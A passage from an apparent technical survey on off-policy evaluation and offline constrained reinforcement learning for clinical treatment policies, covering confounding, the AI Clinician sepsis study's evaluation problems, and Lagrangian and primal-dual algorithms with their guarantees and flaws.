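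Even the method that most often comes close to the best does so in under a third of the experiments. The right choice depends on the problem. FQE does well with little data or when π differs a lot from π_b. The mixed methods are better when the state omits relevant information. In Enduro, an Atari racing game with 1,000 steps, none of the regression methods estimates π's value clearly better than the average return in the data, which ignores π.

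Voloshin and colleagues also question the focus on long horizons. Starting from a short horizon and similar policies, they raise the worst-case trajectory weight by the same amount, either by lengthening the horizon or by making the policies more different. The longer horizon makes the error in the estimates about 10 times larger, and the greater difference between policies makes it about 100 times larger.

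A hospital choosing among several policies may only need to rank them. In *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) test value estimates with DOPE, a set of simulated control tasks with 10 to 96 policies each. They run each policy to find its true value, then measure the estimates' errors, how well the estimates rank the policies, and how much return is lost by picking the policy with the highest estimate.

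DOPE has two parts. In the first, the data come from learning algorithms that explored widely, and the policies were learned offline from the same data. In the second, the data come from sources such as human demonstrations and random actions, and the policies were trained separately. The correlation between the estimated and true rankings is 0.69 in the first and 0.25 in the second. A hospital's situation is probably closer to the second, since clinicians do not explore widely.

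In that second part, FQE has the smallest errors and picks the best policies, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator rank the whole set better. When FQE fails, it can greatly overestimate poor policies, which is dangerous in a safety check. DOPE may be somewhat unfair to weighting methods because it requires them to estimate π_b from the data. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) uses π_b's true action probabilities and gets more accurate results from per-decision importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator. Online shops can often log these probabilities, but the probabilities behind clinicians' treatment choices are unknown.

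Newer methods still use similar tests. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) uses 15 DOPE datasets to evaluate policies inside a learned simulation. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) generates artificial trajectories for the target policy and compares this method with FQE, importance sampling, doubly robust estimation and density ratios, using ten policies per task. No estimator is best in every setting, so other papers study how to choose one for a given dataset. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) proposes algorithms and an experimental protocol for this choice, and *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) uses tournaments to make it.

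### Actions nobody took

All of these tests can compare estimates with the policy's true value because they run the policy in a simulator. Hospital records don't allow this check, and two kinds of error remain no matter how many records there are.

One source of error is actions that never appear in the data. Suppose the policy being evaluated, π, gives a drug to half the patients in some state, clinicians have never given it there, and 80% of the untreated patients survive. Every recorded patient gets a weight of 1/2. Importance sampling then estimates a survival rate of 40%, as if everyone who received the drug would die. Weighted importance sampling estimates 80%, as if the drug had no effect. The estimate from fitted Q evaluation (FQE) depends on how its function class F extrapolates to the drug. The data show only that survival under π is between 40% and 90%, because the treated half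 could have any survival rate from 0% to 100%.

The average weight can reveal this problem, because it should be close to 1 and here it is 0.5. But in long trajectories it can also be far below 1 by chance. In the 20-step example, it is usually zero.

### Causes nobody recorded

The second error comes from confounding, which occurs when some factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. The analyst can adjust for that factor if the records include it, but otherwise every estimator described so far can be wrong.

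Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, but the records do not show which. Treatment raises survival from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. Doctors recognise the severe cases and treat 80% of them, but only 20% of the mild ones. As a result, 59% of treated patients survive, compared with 80% of untreated patients. Treatment appears to lower survival by 21 percentage points, even though survival would be 72.5% if everyone were treated and 65% if nobody were. FQE and importance sampling both reproduce the misleading 59% and 80%, because without severity in the records, every patient appears to have had the same 50% chance of treatment.

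The records would look the same if all patients were alike and treatment really did harm them, so no statistical test can detect that an important cause is missing from the records. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, conclude that clinicians have to judge whether the records contain every important cause.

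Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no hidden causes with a limit on their influence. In this example, judging by the records, every patient seems to have had even odds of being treated. Suppose hidden causes could multiply or divide those odds by at most Γ. A treated patient's true probability of treatment is then between 1/(1+Γ) and Γ/(1+Γ). The correct weight is one divided by this probability, so it lies between 1+1/Γ and 1+Γ instead of being exactly 2.

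The weights of the treated patients must still average 2, because these patients have to represent everyone. For Γ = 4, at most 20% of them can therefore have the largest weight, 5, while the rest have the smallest, 1.25. Giving the large weights to survivors produces the highest survival rate consistent with the data, and giving them to patients who died produces the lowest.

| Γ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if nobody is treated |
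|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 80% |
| 2 | 44% to 69% | 70% to 85% |
| 4 | 37% to 74% | 50% to 88% |

The intervals start to overlap at a Γ of about 2.05. If hidden causes could change the odds of treatment by more than this factor, the records no longer show that treatment is harmful. In the example, severity changes the odds by a factor of 4, and the intervals for Γ = 4 contain the true values of 72.5% and 65%, while those for Γ = 2 do not. The analyst cannot determine Γ from the data and has to justify it from medical knowledge, for instance by asking how strongly a known factor such as blood pressure affects treatment.

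These ranges apply to a single decision. If the odds are even at every step of a sequence, the largest possible weight for each step is Γ times the smallest. Over 13 steps with Γ = 1.5, the correct weights for two trajectories with identical records could therefore differ by a factor of about 195, and the interval may be too wide to be useful.

Stronger assumptions can restore a single estimate. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses recorded variables that carry indirect information about hidden variables. It tests the method in a sepsis simulator with 2,880 states, where the records distinguish only 1,440. The method requires suitable recorded variables, and the analyst has to justify the choice using medical knowledge.

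### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) learned a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in the MIMIC-III database. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, grouped the patients' readings into 750 states, and allowed 25 combinations of doses. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if they died.

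They evaluated the policy with weighted importance sampling. To avoid weights of zero, they assumed that the policy takes its recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. They chose the model with the best lower confidence bound from 500 candidates and tested it on 79,073 admissions from a separate database. The median estimate was 84.5 for the learned policy and 56.9 for the clinicians.

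The separate database guards against picking a policy that did well by luck, but the estimate still looks too optimistic. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and a stay of 13 steps, a value of 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 18%, close to the recorded hospital mortality of 16.4%, while 84.5 corresponds to only about 2%. Better doses of two treatments seem unlikely to prevent nearly nine in ten of these deaths.

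The 1% of other actions does not add much information either. If the policy spreads it evenly over the 24 other dose combinations, each mismatch makes a trajectory's weight about 2,400 times smaller than a match would, for the same clinician probabilities. A few closely matching patients can still dominate the result. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

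The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all the weights are equal. But if one patient has a weight of 1,000 and 99 others each have a weight of 1, it is only about 1.2.

Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom (including Komorowski) also worked on the AI Clinician, examine the problem using a policy they learned from 19,275 MIMIC-III patients. The policy has the same 750 states, 25 actions and four-hour steps as the published AI Clinician, but it is a different policy. They split the data at random 50 times into training and test sets. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients in each test set received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommends, and all the others have a weight of zero.

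Those 25 patients are not a fair sample, because their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Short stays match the policy more often because there are fewer chances to disagree. If clinicians and the policy agreed independently at 70% of steps, 24% of four-step stays would match, but only 1% of 13-step stays. Even with a fair sample of 25 patients, the estimated survival rate would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. A policy that always takes the clinicians' most common action would be far easier to evaluate, but only 167 patients match it.

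Gottesman and colleagues' estimates are correspondingly unreliable. Unweighted methods give values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Weighted per-decision importance sampling gives plausible values but ranks a policy of never treating anyone above all the others. The only patients whose care matched that policy were those whom doctors left untreated, who were less ill to begin with.

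Komorowski and colleagues also report that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues find the same pattern for their own policy, but also for random doses and for no treatment. Almost any policy appears to do well on this test because sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, and most recommended doses are small compared with the highest ones.

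They recommend that researchers check the distribution of the weights, ask clinicians to review the policy, and consider only policies close to current practice. Policies that give several treatments a reasonable probability are also easier to evaluate, because more patients then have a weight above zero.

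## Learning under cost limits with Lagrange multipliers

A policy with a high estimated return may still harm more patients than a hospital will accept. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) rules out such policies by requiring J_c(π) ≤ τ. Each kind of harm has its own cost function and limit. These costs can be defined after the data were collected. For example, a hospital can compute hours of low blood pressure from old charts, as long as the charts include blood pressure.

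### A limit and a penalty

Suppose policy A has a return of 10 and a violation rate of 0.3, policy B has a return of 4 and a violation rate of 0, and the limit τ is 0.1. If the hospital has to use one policy for every patient, only B is allowed. But it can also choose between them at random for each patient. Using A with probability p gives an expected return of 4 + 6p and a violation rate of 0.3p. The largest p within the limit is 1/3, which gives an expected return of 6.

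With a fixed penalty, the learner instead maximises J(π) − λJ_c(π), where λ is the penalty per violation. A then scores 10 − 0.3λ and B scores 4, so the learner picks A when λ is below 20 and B when it is above 20. At λ = 20, A, B and all mixtures of the two score 4, so the learner could pick A, whose violation rate is three times the limit.

Le and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every limit has a corresponding penalty and vice versa. For example, the Kullback–Leibler penalty in regularised learning corresponds to a limit on the divergence from the reference policy. But when the limit is given, their proof shows only that the solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalised one, which can have other solutions that break the limit.

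The right penalty also depends on facts the designer doesn't know in advance. If A had a return of 16 instead of 10, the two policies would tie at a penalty of 40. A designer who had set the penalty at 30 would then get A instead of B, and the violation rate would rise from 0 to 0.3. If the designer had instead limited the violation rate to 0.1, the best mixture would use A one time in three whether A's return was 10 or 16, and only the mixture's return would change.

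### The Lagrangian

The Lagrangian combines the objective and the limit in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − τ), with λ ≥ 0

The constrained problem can be treated as a game in which an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which makes L equal to J(π). The policy that maximizes this worst-case value of L therefore solves the constrained problem.

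Now let the opponent pick λ first. In the example, the learner's best response gives

max{10 − 0.2λ, 4 + 0.1λ}

This is lowest at λ = 20, where both terms equal 6, the same value as before. The Lagrange multiplier is 20. It is also the rate at which the best return rises as the limit τ increases, so raising τ from 0.1 to 0.11 raises the best return by 20 × 0.01 = 0.2.

Strong duality holds when the order of the two choices makes no difference. It fails here without mixtures, because the learner gets 4 when choosing first but 6 when choosing second. Le and colleagues therefore allow mixtures. They also assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to have a cost strictly below the limit, as B does.

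A CMDP is easy to solve if the transition probabilities are known and there are few states. It is a linear program over occupancy measures, like the one Zhan and colleagues start from, with the added constraint that the average cost under d is at most (1−γ)τ. With hospital records, the transition probabilities are unknown and there are far too many states.

### A game over fixed data

Le and colleagues were the first to address learning under cost limits from a fixed dataset. They adapted Agarwal and colleagues' 2018 approach to fair classification. A designer can check a fairness constraint by running the classifier on the training data, but checking a policy's cost limit requires off-policy evaluation, for which Le and colleagues used fitted Q-evaluation (FQE).

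Their algorithm is a repeated game. One player picks a policy, and the other sets a price for each of m constraints. The prices can add up to at most λ_max, which the designer chooses. An extra constraint that always holds exactly takes up whatever part of λ_max the others do not use, and all m+1 prices start out equal. Each round has five steps:

1. Run fitted Q-iteration (FQI) on the records, with the reward reduced by each cost times its current price. This gives the policy π_t.
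2. Use FQE to estimate the return of π_t and each of its costs.
3. Form the mixture π̂ of all policies so far, with equal weights, and average all the prices so far.
4. Compute the highest Lagrangian value that FQI can reach against the average prices, and the lowest value that any allowed prices would give the mixture. If the gap between the two is at most ω, stop and return π̂.
5. Otherwise, multiply each price by exp(η × (estimated cost − limit)) and rescale the prices so that they add up to λ_max.

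The learning rate η controls how fast the Lagrange multipliers change. The mixture's return and costs are the averages of its member policies' returns and costs, so estimating them requires no additional regressions.

The stopping rule makes sense because, with exact estimates, the first number in step 4 is at least J(π*), where π* is now the best policy within the limits, and the second is at most J(π̂), the mixture's return. So if the gap between the two numbers is ω, the mixture's return is at most ω below J(π*).

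In the two-policy example, let λ_max = 60 and η = 1, and suppose all estimates are exact. The multiplier starts at 30, so the learner picks B, and the multiplier falls because B stays under the limit. After seven rounds it is 19.9. The learner then picks A, which raises the multiplier to 22.7, and two more rounds of B bring it back to 19.9. The sequence A, B, B then repeats. After 100 rounds, the mixture contains A 31 times, which gives a violation rate of 0.093, a return of 5.86 and a gap of about 0.3. The share of A approaches one third because A exceeds the limit by 0.2 and B is 0.1 below it.

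Le and colleagues prove that with a suitable η the gap falls to ω within

16 λ_max² R_c² ln(m+1) / ω²

rounds, where R_c is the largest possible expected cost. For the example, with R_c = 0.3 and ω = 0.3, this is about 40,000 rounds, although 100 were enough. Each round takes two runs of FQI and 2(m+1) runs of FQE, so a designer has to hope that the bound is as loose in practice as it is here. The number of constraints matters little, since it appears only in the logarithm.

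The proof assumes that each FQI policy is the best one according to FQE's estimates. This may not be true, because FQI and FQE are separate regressions with separate errors. If it isn't, the gap may stay above a small ω no matter how many rounds the algorithm runs.

Errors in FQE also affect the result directly. Suppose FQE estimates A's violation rate as 0.2 instead of 0.3. Each round of A then appears to exceed the limit by only 0.1, so the algorithm uses A half the time. The mixture's estimated violation rate is 0.1, as required, but its true rate is 0.15. If FQE estimated A's rate to be below 0.1, the multiplier would keep falling and the learner would end up using A almost every time.

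### The sign of the price update

Step 5 above differs from the algorithm that Le and colleagues print, which scales each Lagrange multiplier by exp(−η × (estimated cost − limit)) and so reduces the penalty for a violation after one occurs. In the example, a multiplier below 20 would lead the learner to pick A, which violates the limit, so the multiplier would fall further and the learner would pick A forever. A multiplier above 20 would keep rising, and the learner would pick B forever.

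The minus sign also contradicts the paper's analysis. The convergence proof requires the updated multipliers to penalise violations almost as much as the fixed multipliers that penalise them most, which calls for a plus sign. An alternative version in the appendix, which updates the multipliers by ordinary gradient steps, has the same wrong sign. *New Frameworks for Structured Policy Learning* (Le, 2020), a doctoral thesis that includes a revised version of the paper, repeats the minus sign in the main algorithm.

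The mistake is probably only in the text. In the driving experiment, the learned policy violates the braking limit in the first few rounds and then satisfies it, as it would with the plus sign.

### What the guarantee covers

The theoretical guarantee combines the errors of the game, FQI and FQE. Let R be the largest possible return and V = R + λ_max R_c, a bound on the values that FQI has to fit once it subtracts the priced costs. As in the FQE bound, K is the number of regression rounds, D is the complexity of F, and C covers policies that may change at every step. With probability at least 1−δ, the return satisfies

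J(π̂) ≥ J(π*) − ω − (4+λ_max)γ/(1−γ)³ × [ √C ε + 2γ^{K/2} V ]

and every cost satisfies

J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + 2(V+ω)/λ_max + √γ/(1−γ)^{3/2} × [ √C ε + 2γ^{K/2} V/√(1−γ) ]

when the number of records is of order

n = (V⁴/ε²) × ( ln(K(m+1)/δ) + D ln(V²/ε²) + ln D )

The assumptions are demanding. C must be finite, so the data must cover even policies that violate the limits, which FQI may pick while the multipliers are small. F must be complete under FQI's Bellman updates, whose rewards change with the multipliers, and under FQE's updates for every policy the algorithm produces. Some policy must also satisfy every limit by some margin.

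The factor 4+λ_max appears because the Lagrangian multiplies each cost by its Lagrange multiplier. If FQE's estimate of every cost is off by 0.01 and the multipliers add up to 30, the Lagrangian can be off by 0.3.

The bound on cost has a more serious problem. Le and colleagues say that the limits hold approximately if λ_max and K are large enough and ε is small enough. But V itself contains λ_max, so the second term is

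2(V+ω)/λ_max = 2R_c + 2(R+ω)/λ_max

This never falls below 2R_c, however large λ_max is. No policy has a cost above R_c, so the printed bound holds for every policy, even the most harmful one, and guarantees nothing.

The thesis's appendix contains a better bound than its theorem. The appendix's lemma on constraint violations has R where the theorem has V, and the last step of the proof replaces R with the larger V for no apparent reason. Without that step, the slack is 2(R+ω)/λ_max, which does vanish as λ_max grows.

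To see why the lemma holds, suppose FQE estimates that the mixture exceeds some limit by v. Putting all of λ_max on that constraint lowers the mixture's Lagrangian value to at most J(π̂) − λ_max v. Any policy that satisfies the limits has a Lagrangian value at least as high as its return, whatever the multipliers. Since the gap is at most ω, λ_max v is at most the mixture's return minus that policy's return, plus ω. If returns lie between −R and R, then v is at most (2R+ω)/λ_max, which is within the lemma's bound.

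Even the corrected guarantee requires a great deal of data. For large λ_max, V⁴ grows as λ_max⁴, and ε has to shrink in proportion to 1/λ_max to keep the loss of return fixed. The required number of records, n, therefore grows roughly as λ_max⁶. Halving the slack doubles λ_max, which multiplies n by about 64.

A small λ_max is risky for a different reason. If λ_max is 10 in the two-policy example, λ cannot reach 20, so the learner picks A in every round. As λ approaches 10, the gap shrinks to zero, and the algorithm stops normally and returns a policy with a violation rate of 0.3. The stopping rule cannot detect this, so the designer has to compare the returned policy's estimated cost with τ.

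### Two experiments

Le and colleagues test the algorithm on FrozenLake and CarRacing, where they also test FQE. In FrozenLake, the policy has to reach a goal on an icy grid without stepping into a hole. The return is the probability of reaching the goal, the cost is the probability of falling into a hole, and the cost limit τ is 0.1, about 75% of the data-gathering policy's cost. The main text describes the data-gathering policy as a shortest-path policy with random mistakes, but according to the appendix, it acts at random 95% of the time. The difference matters because nearly random actions cover a small grid much better than a competent policy does.

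The gap falls quickly and steadily. The learned policy stays within the limit throughout, and its return approaches that of an online agent trained without a constraint. It also achieves a higher return and a lower cost than the policy that gathered the data. The limit evidently reduces return very little here, as expected, because a player who falls into a hole cannot reach the goal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how the algorithm handles a real conflict between return and cost.

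The experiments' settings are also far from what the theory recommends. With their λ_max = 30 and R = R_c = 1, the printed slack is more than 2, although the cost is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The corrected slack is at least 0.067, so the theorem would allow a cost of about 0.17 even with perfect estimates. For ω = 0.1, the theory calls for η of about 0.0008 and up to a million rounds, but the experiments use η = 50. With γ = 0.9 and C = 10, keeping the loss from estimation errors below 0.1 would take about 10¹⁸ records, before counting the terms for δ and D. The algorithm works with 5,000 trajectories, which is good news for practice, but the theorem does not explain why.

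CarRacing is a harder test, with 96 × 96 pixel images as states and 12 combinations of steering, gas and braking as actions. The car earns a reward for each new tile of track and loses a little for every time step. One constraint limits how often it brakes and the other how far it strays from the centre of the lane. Both conflict with speed, because a fast driver cuts corners and brakes hard before turns. Each limit is 75% of the level of an online agent trained only for speed. The roughly 94,000 transitions come from a randomised version of such an agent, and both FQI and FQE use convolutional neural networks.

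After early violations of the braking limit, the mixture satisfies both constraints. Its return is comparable to the unconstrained online agent's, and it clearly improves on the data-gathering policy in return and on both constraints. But the result comes from a single simulated task, and the data come from a noisy version of a good driver, the kind of dataset that Xiao and colleagues consider unrealistic.

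### Comparison with fixed penalties

A simpler approach is to fix the Lagrange multipliers and train once. Le and colleagues try this with least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), an older offline method with linear value functions. They give it features from a well-performing FQI network and the same multipliers their own algorithm tried. LSPI achieves a good return but violates the limits. This comparison changes both the learning method and how the multipliers are set, so it cannot show which change made the difference.

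A grid search over multipliers is more informative because it also includes FQI. About 10% of the policies in the search satisfy both constraints, and none of those come from LSPI. So fixed multipliers can work with FQI, but the designer has to find the right ones. Costs also change abruptly between neighbouring multipliers. The two-policy example shows why, since raising the multiplier from 19 to 21 lowers the violation rate from 0.3 to 0.

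Trying every combination of ten values for each multiplier takes 100 training runs with two constraints and 10,000 with four. For the game, the bound on the number of rounds rises by less than half between two constraints and four, if λ_max and the other quantities stay the same. With either method, the designer still needs off-policy evaluation to find out which policies meet the limits.

### Using a mixture

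The algorithm returns a mixture of the policies from all the rounds. To use it, the hospital draws one policy at random when a patient arrives and follows it for the whole stay. The guarantee applies to the average over these draws. In the two-policy example, a third of the patients get policy A and face a violation rate of 0.3, and the rest face none. Each patient's risk is about 0.1 before the draw, but a doctor who sees that a patient drew policy A knows that this patient's risk is three times the limit.

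If the hospital draws a policy only once and uses it for everyone, there is a one-in-three chance that the hospital-wide violation rate is 0.3. Using the policy from the last round is no safer, because the rounds repeat the sequence A, B, B and the last policy may well be A.

Another option is a single policy that makes random choices in each state. It takes action a in state s with probability

π(a | s) = the sum over t of d^{π_t}(s, a) / the sum over t of d^{π_t}(s)

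where d^{π_t}(s) is the total occupancy of state s under π_t. This policy has the same occupancy measure as the mixture, so its return and costs are the same. It spreads the risk over the decisions within each stay instead of settling it on arrival. But the occupancies depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so a hospital would have to estimate them, with the usual difficulties where the data are thin.

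Le and colleagues suggest choosing the one policy in the mixture with the best FQE estimates. This would probably work in their driving experiment, since the individual policies almost always meet both limits and tend to have higher returns than the data-gathering policy. In the two-policy example, this approach means using B for everyone, which gives a return of 4 instead of 6.

Choosing policies by their estimated costs also favours those whose costs FQE underestimates. Suppose a mixture has 20 members, all with a true violation rate of 0.12, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The chance that at least one member appears to meet a limit of 0.1 is about 97%. In practice the estimates share a dataset, so their errors are correlated and the chance is lower, but the policy that looks safest is still likely to be less safe than estimated.

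## How much data a cost limit requires

The game of Le and colleagues estimates the cost of every policy it tries, including those that get almost no weight in the final mixture, which is one reason its guarantee needs a finite C. Pessimistic methods need the data to cover only one good policy when there is no cost limit, but a guarantee that needs so little coverage is much harder to achieve with a limit.

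### Policies tried along the way

Suppose a hospital wants to keep the violation rate at or below τ = 0.1 and can choose among three policies. Its records cover the first two equally and contain nothing like the third.

| Policy | Share of records | Return | True violation rate | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1/2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 1/2 | 6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| New | 0 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

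The standard policy is the best choice. A mix of the cautious and new policies can use the new one only a fifth of the time if it is to stay within the limit, which gives a return of 4.6. The data cover the standard policy well, so C* is 2, but C is infinite.

If the multiplier starts at zero, the learner first picks the new policy, which has the highest return. The regression has to extrapolate to this policy and estimates its violation rate at 0.05, so the policy seems to satisfy the limit. The multiplier therefore stays at zero, and the learner picks the new policy in every round, even though its true violation rate is five times what the hospital allows. With the true rate, the multiplier would rise, and once it passed 2.5 the learner would switch to the standard policy and stay there. More records do not help, because none of them involves the new policy.

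Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain why updating the multiplier requires more coverage than improving the policy. For policy improvement, they only have to bound the difference between the learner's policy and π*, the best policy within the limits. They can bound it by an average over the states that π* visits, so the data only need to cover π*. But the multiplier's update depends on whether the current policy's cost is above or below τ. The learner has to estimate that cost itself, so they still require the data to cover every policy the learner can choose.

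The PDCA algorithm changes the policy in small steps. After each step, it sets the multiplier to its highest allowed value if the estimated cost is above the limit, and to zero otherwise. An estimate on the wrong side of the limit does little harm when the true cost is close to the limit, but in the example it removes the whole penalty from a very harmful policy.

PDCA does relax Le and colleagues' assumption of Bellman completeness. It instead requires F to contain the reward and cost value functions of every policy, and W to contain the density ratio of π*. On small random problems with 10 states and five actions, PDCA performed better than the earlier game.

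### The Slater constant

The Slater constant is the margin by which the safest policy stays under the limit:

ζ = max over π of τ − J_c(π)

In the example, the margin ζ is 0.1. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the largest possible total discounted cost is 1/(1−γ), so the margin as a share of that maximum is m = (1−γ)ζ.

The margin determines how large the multiplier may have to be. At the optimal multiplier λ*, no policy has a Lagrangian value above J(π*). The safest policy's Lagrangian value is its return plus λ*ζ, so

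λ* ≤ (J(π*) − return of the safest policy) / ζ ≤ 1/m

The first bound is (6 − 4)/0.1 = 20 in the example.

A designer who knows m can therefore set the cap λ_max to 1 + 1/m, as Hong and colleagues do. This cap is high enough to keep the game from settling on a harmful policy. It also gives a better bound on violations than the earlier game's bound, which required an ever larger cap. If the learned mixture exceeds the limit by v and the game has a gap of ω, then λ_max v is at most J(π̂) − J(π*) + ω, by the same argument as for the earlier game. But exceeding the limit by v can raise the return above J(π*) by at most λ*v, so (λ_max − λ*)v ≤ ω. Since λ_max − λ* is at least 1, v is at most ω.

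With ε as a fraction of the largest possible return and cost, PDCA needs

n = O( C₂ ln(|F||Π||W|/δ) / ((1−γ)² m² ε²) )

records for a single cost limit, where C₂ is the largest average squared density ratio of any policy. For C₂ = 10, γ = 0.9, m = ε = 0.1 and a log term of 20, this is 2 × 10⁸, before the unknown constant.

### Searching over occupancies

Another approach avoids evaluating policies one by one and searches over occupancy measures instead. The constrained problem is then the linear program of Zhan and colleagues with a cost limit added:

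maximise the sum over s and a of d(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to the flow condition in every state, d(s, a) ≥ 0, and

the sum over s and a of d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1−γ)τ

As before, the learner writes d as w × μ and attaches a multiplier v(s) to each flow condition. With a multiplier λ for the cost limit and a fixed start state s₀, the Lagrangian becomes

(1−γ)v(s₀) + E_μ[ w(s, a)(r − λc + γv(s′) − v(s)) ] + λ(1−γ)τ

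The learner can estimate the expectation by averaging over its records. The multiplier λ now responds to a reweighted average of recorded costs. In the example, weighting the standard policy's records by 2 and the cautious policy's by 0 gives the correct rate of 0.1. No weights can represent the new policy, so the calculation never includes its cost.

Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, use this idea for linear MDPs with p features in which the costs are also linear. The return and cost of an occupancy measure then depend only on its average feature vector. The algorithm searches over weighted averages of the recorded feature vectors, with weights no larger than C*. Up to sampling error, the average feature vector of π* is among them. The number of records needed is

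n = O( C*² p³ ln(…) / ((1−γ)² m² ε²) )

where the logarithm includes p, n and 1/δ. This improves on the 1/ε⁴ rate of Gabbianelli and colleagues, who did not consider cost limits. But for 20 features, C* = 2 and the other inputs as above, it is still 3.2 × 10¹⁰ before the logarithm.

For general function classes, turning w into a policy is a further problem, because the policy's action probabilities in each state are proportional to w × μ, and μ is unknown. Practical methods such as COptiDICE instead train a policy to imitate the recorded actions, weighting each record by w. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) shows that this can fail even when w is a good estimate.

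In their example, there are two equally common types of patient and two actions, and the choice of action matters only for the second type. The learner chooses between two policies with returns of 1/2 and 1/14. The better policy fits the weighted records better for the second type but worse for the first. With unlimited data, the learner would favor the better policy by a small margin, but the estimated weights depend on n in a way that shrinks this margin as 1/n. Random variation in the counts then makes the learner pick the worse policy with probability at least 1/4, however large n is.

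Their own algorithm, PDOCRL, therefore includes the policy in the Lagrangian:

L(w, π; Q, λ) = (1−γ)Q(s₀, π) + E_μ[ w(s, a)(r − λc + γQ(s′, π) − Q(s, a)) ] + λ(1−γ)τ

Here Q(s, π) is the average of Q(s, a) over π's actions. The expression equals (1−γ)(J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − τ)) if either w is the density ratio of π or Q is the value function of π for the reward r − λc. So, as in doubly robust estimation, only one of w and Q has to be correct.

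### False saddle points

PDOCRL looks for a saddle point of L, where changing w and π cannot raise L and changing Q and λ cannot lower it. If w, π and Q can be any functions, every saddle point gives an optimal policy. If they are restricted to smaller function classes, a saddle point can give a policy that is not optimal, even if the classes contain the optimal policy, its density ratio and the optimal value function.

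Ko and colleagues construct an example with γ = 1/2. Going left at the start leads to a reward of 1 in every later step. Going right leads to a second choice, where left gives a reward of 2 in every later step and right gives no reward. Both first actions have value 1 under Q*. One policy always goes left and is optimal, while the other goes right twice and gets no reward. W contains only the optimal policy's density ratio, and the class for Q contains only Q* and larger multiples of it.

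The Lagrangian L includes Q's Bellman error only where w puts weight, which is on the left path, and Q* has no error there. L uses Q*'s value for going right as the bad policy's start value. That value is 1 because Q* assumes the optimal choice afterwards. L is therefore 1/2 for both policies, and no function in the class can lower it for the bad one. The bad policy is part of a saddle point. The cost limit doesn't cause this, because every policy in the example satisfies it.

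The bad policy's own value function gives going right a value of 0. Adding this function to the class lowers L to 0 for the bad policy, which removes the false saddle point. In general, Ko and colleagues require the class for Q to contain two value functions for every policy in Π, one for the reward r and one for r − (1 + 1/m)c. The first is used to detect policies with too low a return, and the second to detect policies that break the limit. If some policy also satisfies the limit with a margin, every saddle point gives an optimal policy.

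This condition is restrictive in the same way as the one for Bellman-consistent pessimism. Zhan and colleagues avoid it by adding a penalty to the objective, but their sample bound then grows faster than 1/ε². Ko and colleagues leave open whether a weaker condition would be enough for an iterative algorithm like theirs.

With this condition, and with W containing the density ratio of π*, PDOCRL loses at most ε in return and exceeds the limit by at most ε when

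n = O( C*² (1/m + 1/(1−γ))² ln(|W||Π||Q|/δ) / ε² )

where |Q| is the size of the class for Q, and ε is again a fraction of the largest possible return and cost. The margin and the horizon now appear in a sum rather than a product. For m = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the squared sum is 400, whereas 1/((1−γ)²m²) is 10,000. With C* = 2, ε = 0.1 and a log term of 20, the bound is 3.2 million records. But the learner must know upper bounds on C* and 1/m, and the records alone cannot provide a bound on C*.

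Ko and colleagues also compare PDOCRL with two other methods from 2024, WSAC (Wei and colleagues) and POCC (Zhang and colleagues). The table below adds the linear method to this comparison. "Efficient" means an algorithm needs only a polynomial number of calls to standard optimisation routines.

| Method | Data must cover | Efficient | Needs μ or a reference policy | What the function classes must contain |
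|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Le and colleagues | Every policy | Yes | No | Bellman updates for every policy |
| PDCA | Every policy | No | No | Every policy's value functions, density ratio of π* |
| WSAC | One policy | No | Yes | Every policy's value functions, density ratio of the reference policy |
| POCC | π* | Yes | Yes | Density ratio of π*, an extra function for each ratio in W |
| Linear method | π* | Yes | No | Linear functions, for a linear process |
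| PDOCRL | π* | Yes | No | Every policy's value functions, density ratio of π* |

For PDCA, their comparison lists the density ratios of all policies, but the 2023 paper assumes only that W contains the one for π*.

### Allowing small violations or none

Most of these guarantees let the learned policy exceed the limit slightly. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) distinguishes relaxed feasibility from strict feasibility. Both require J(π̂) ≥ J(π*) − ε with high probability. Relaxed feasibility also requires J_c(π̂) ≤ τ + ε, while strict feasibility requires J_c(π̂) ≤ τ. Even strict feasibility limits only the expected cost, so individual patients can still have far more violations than the limit allows.

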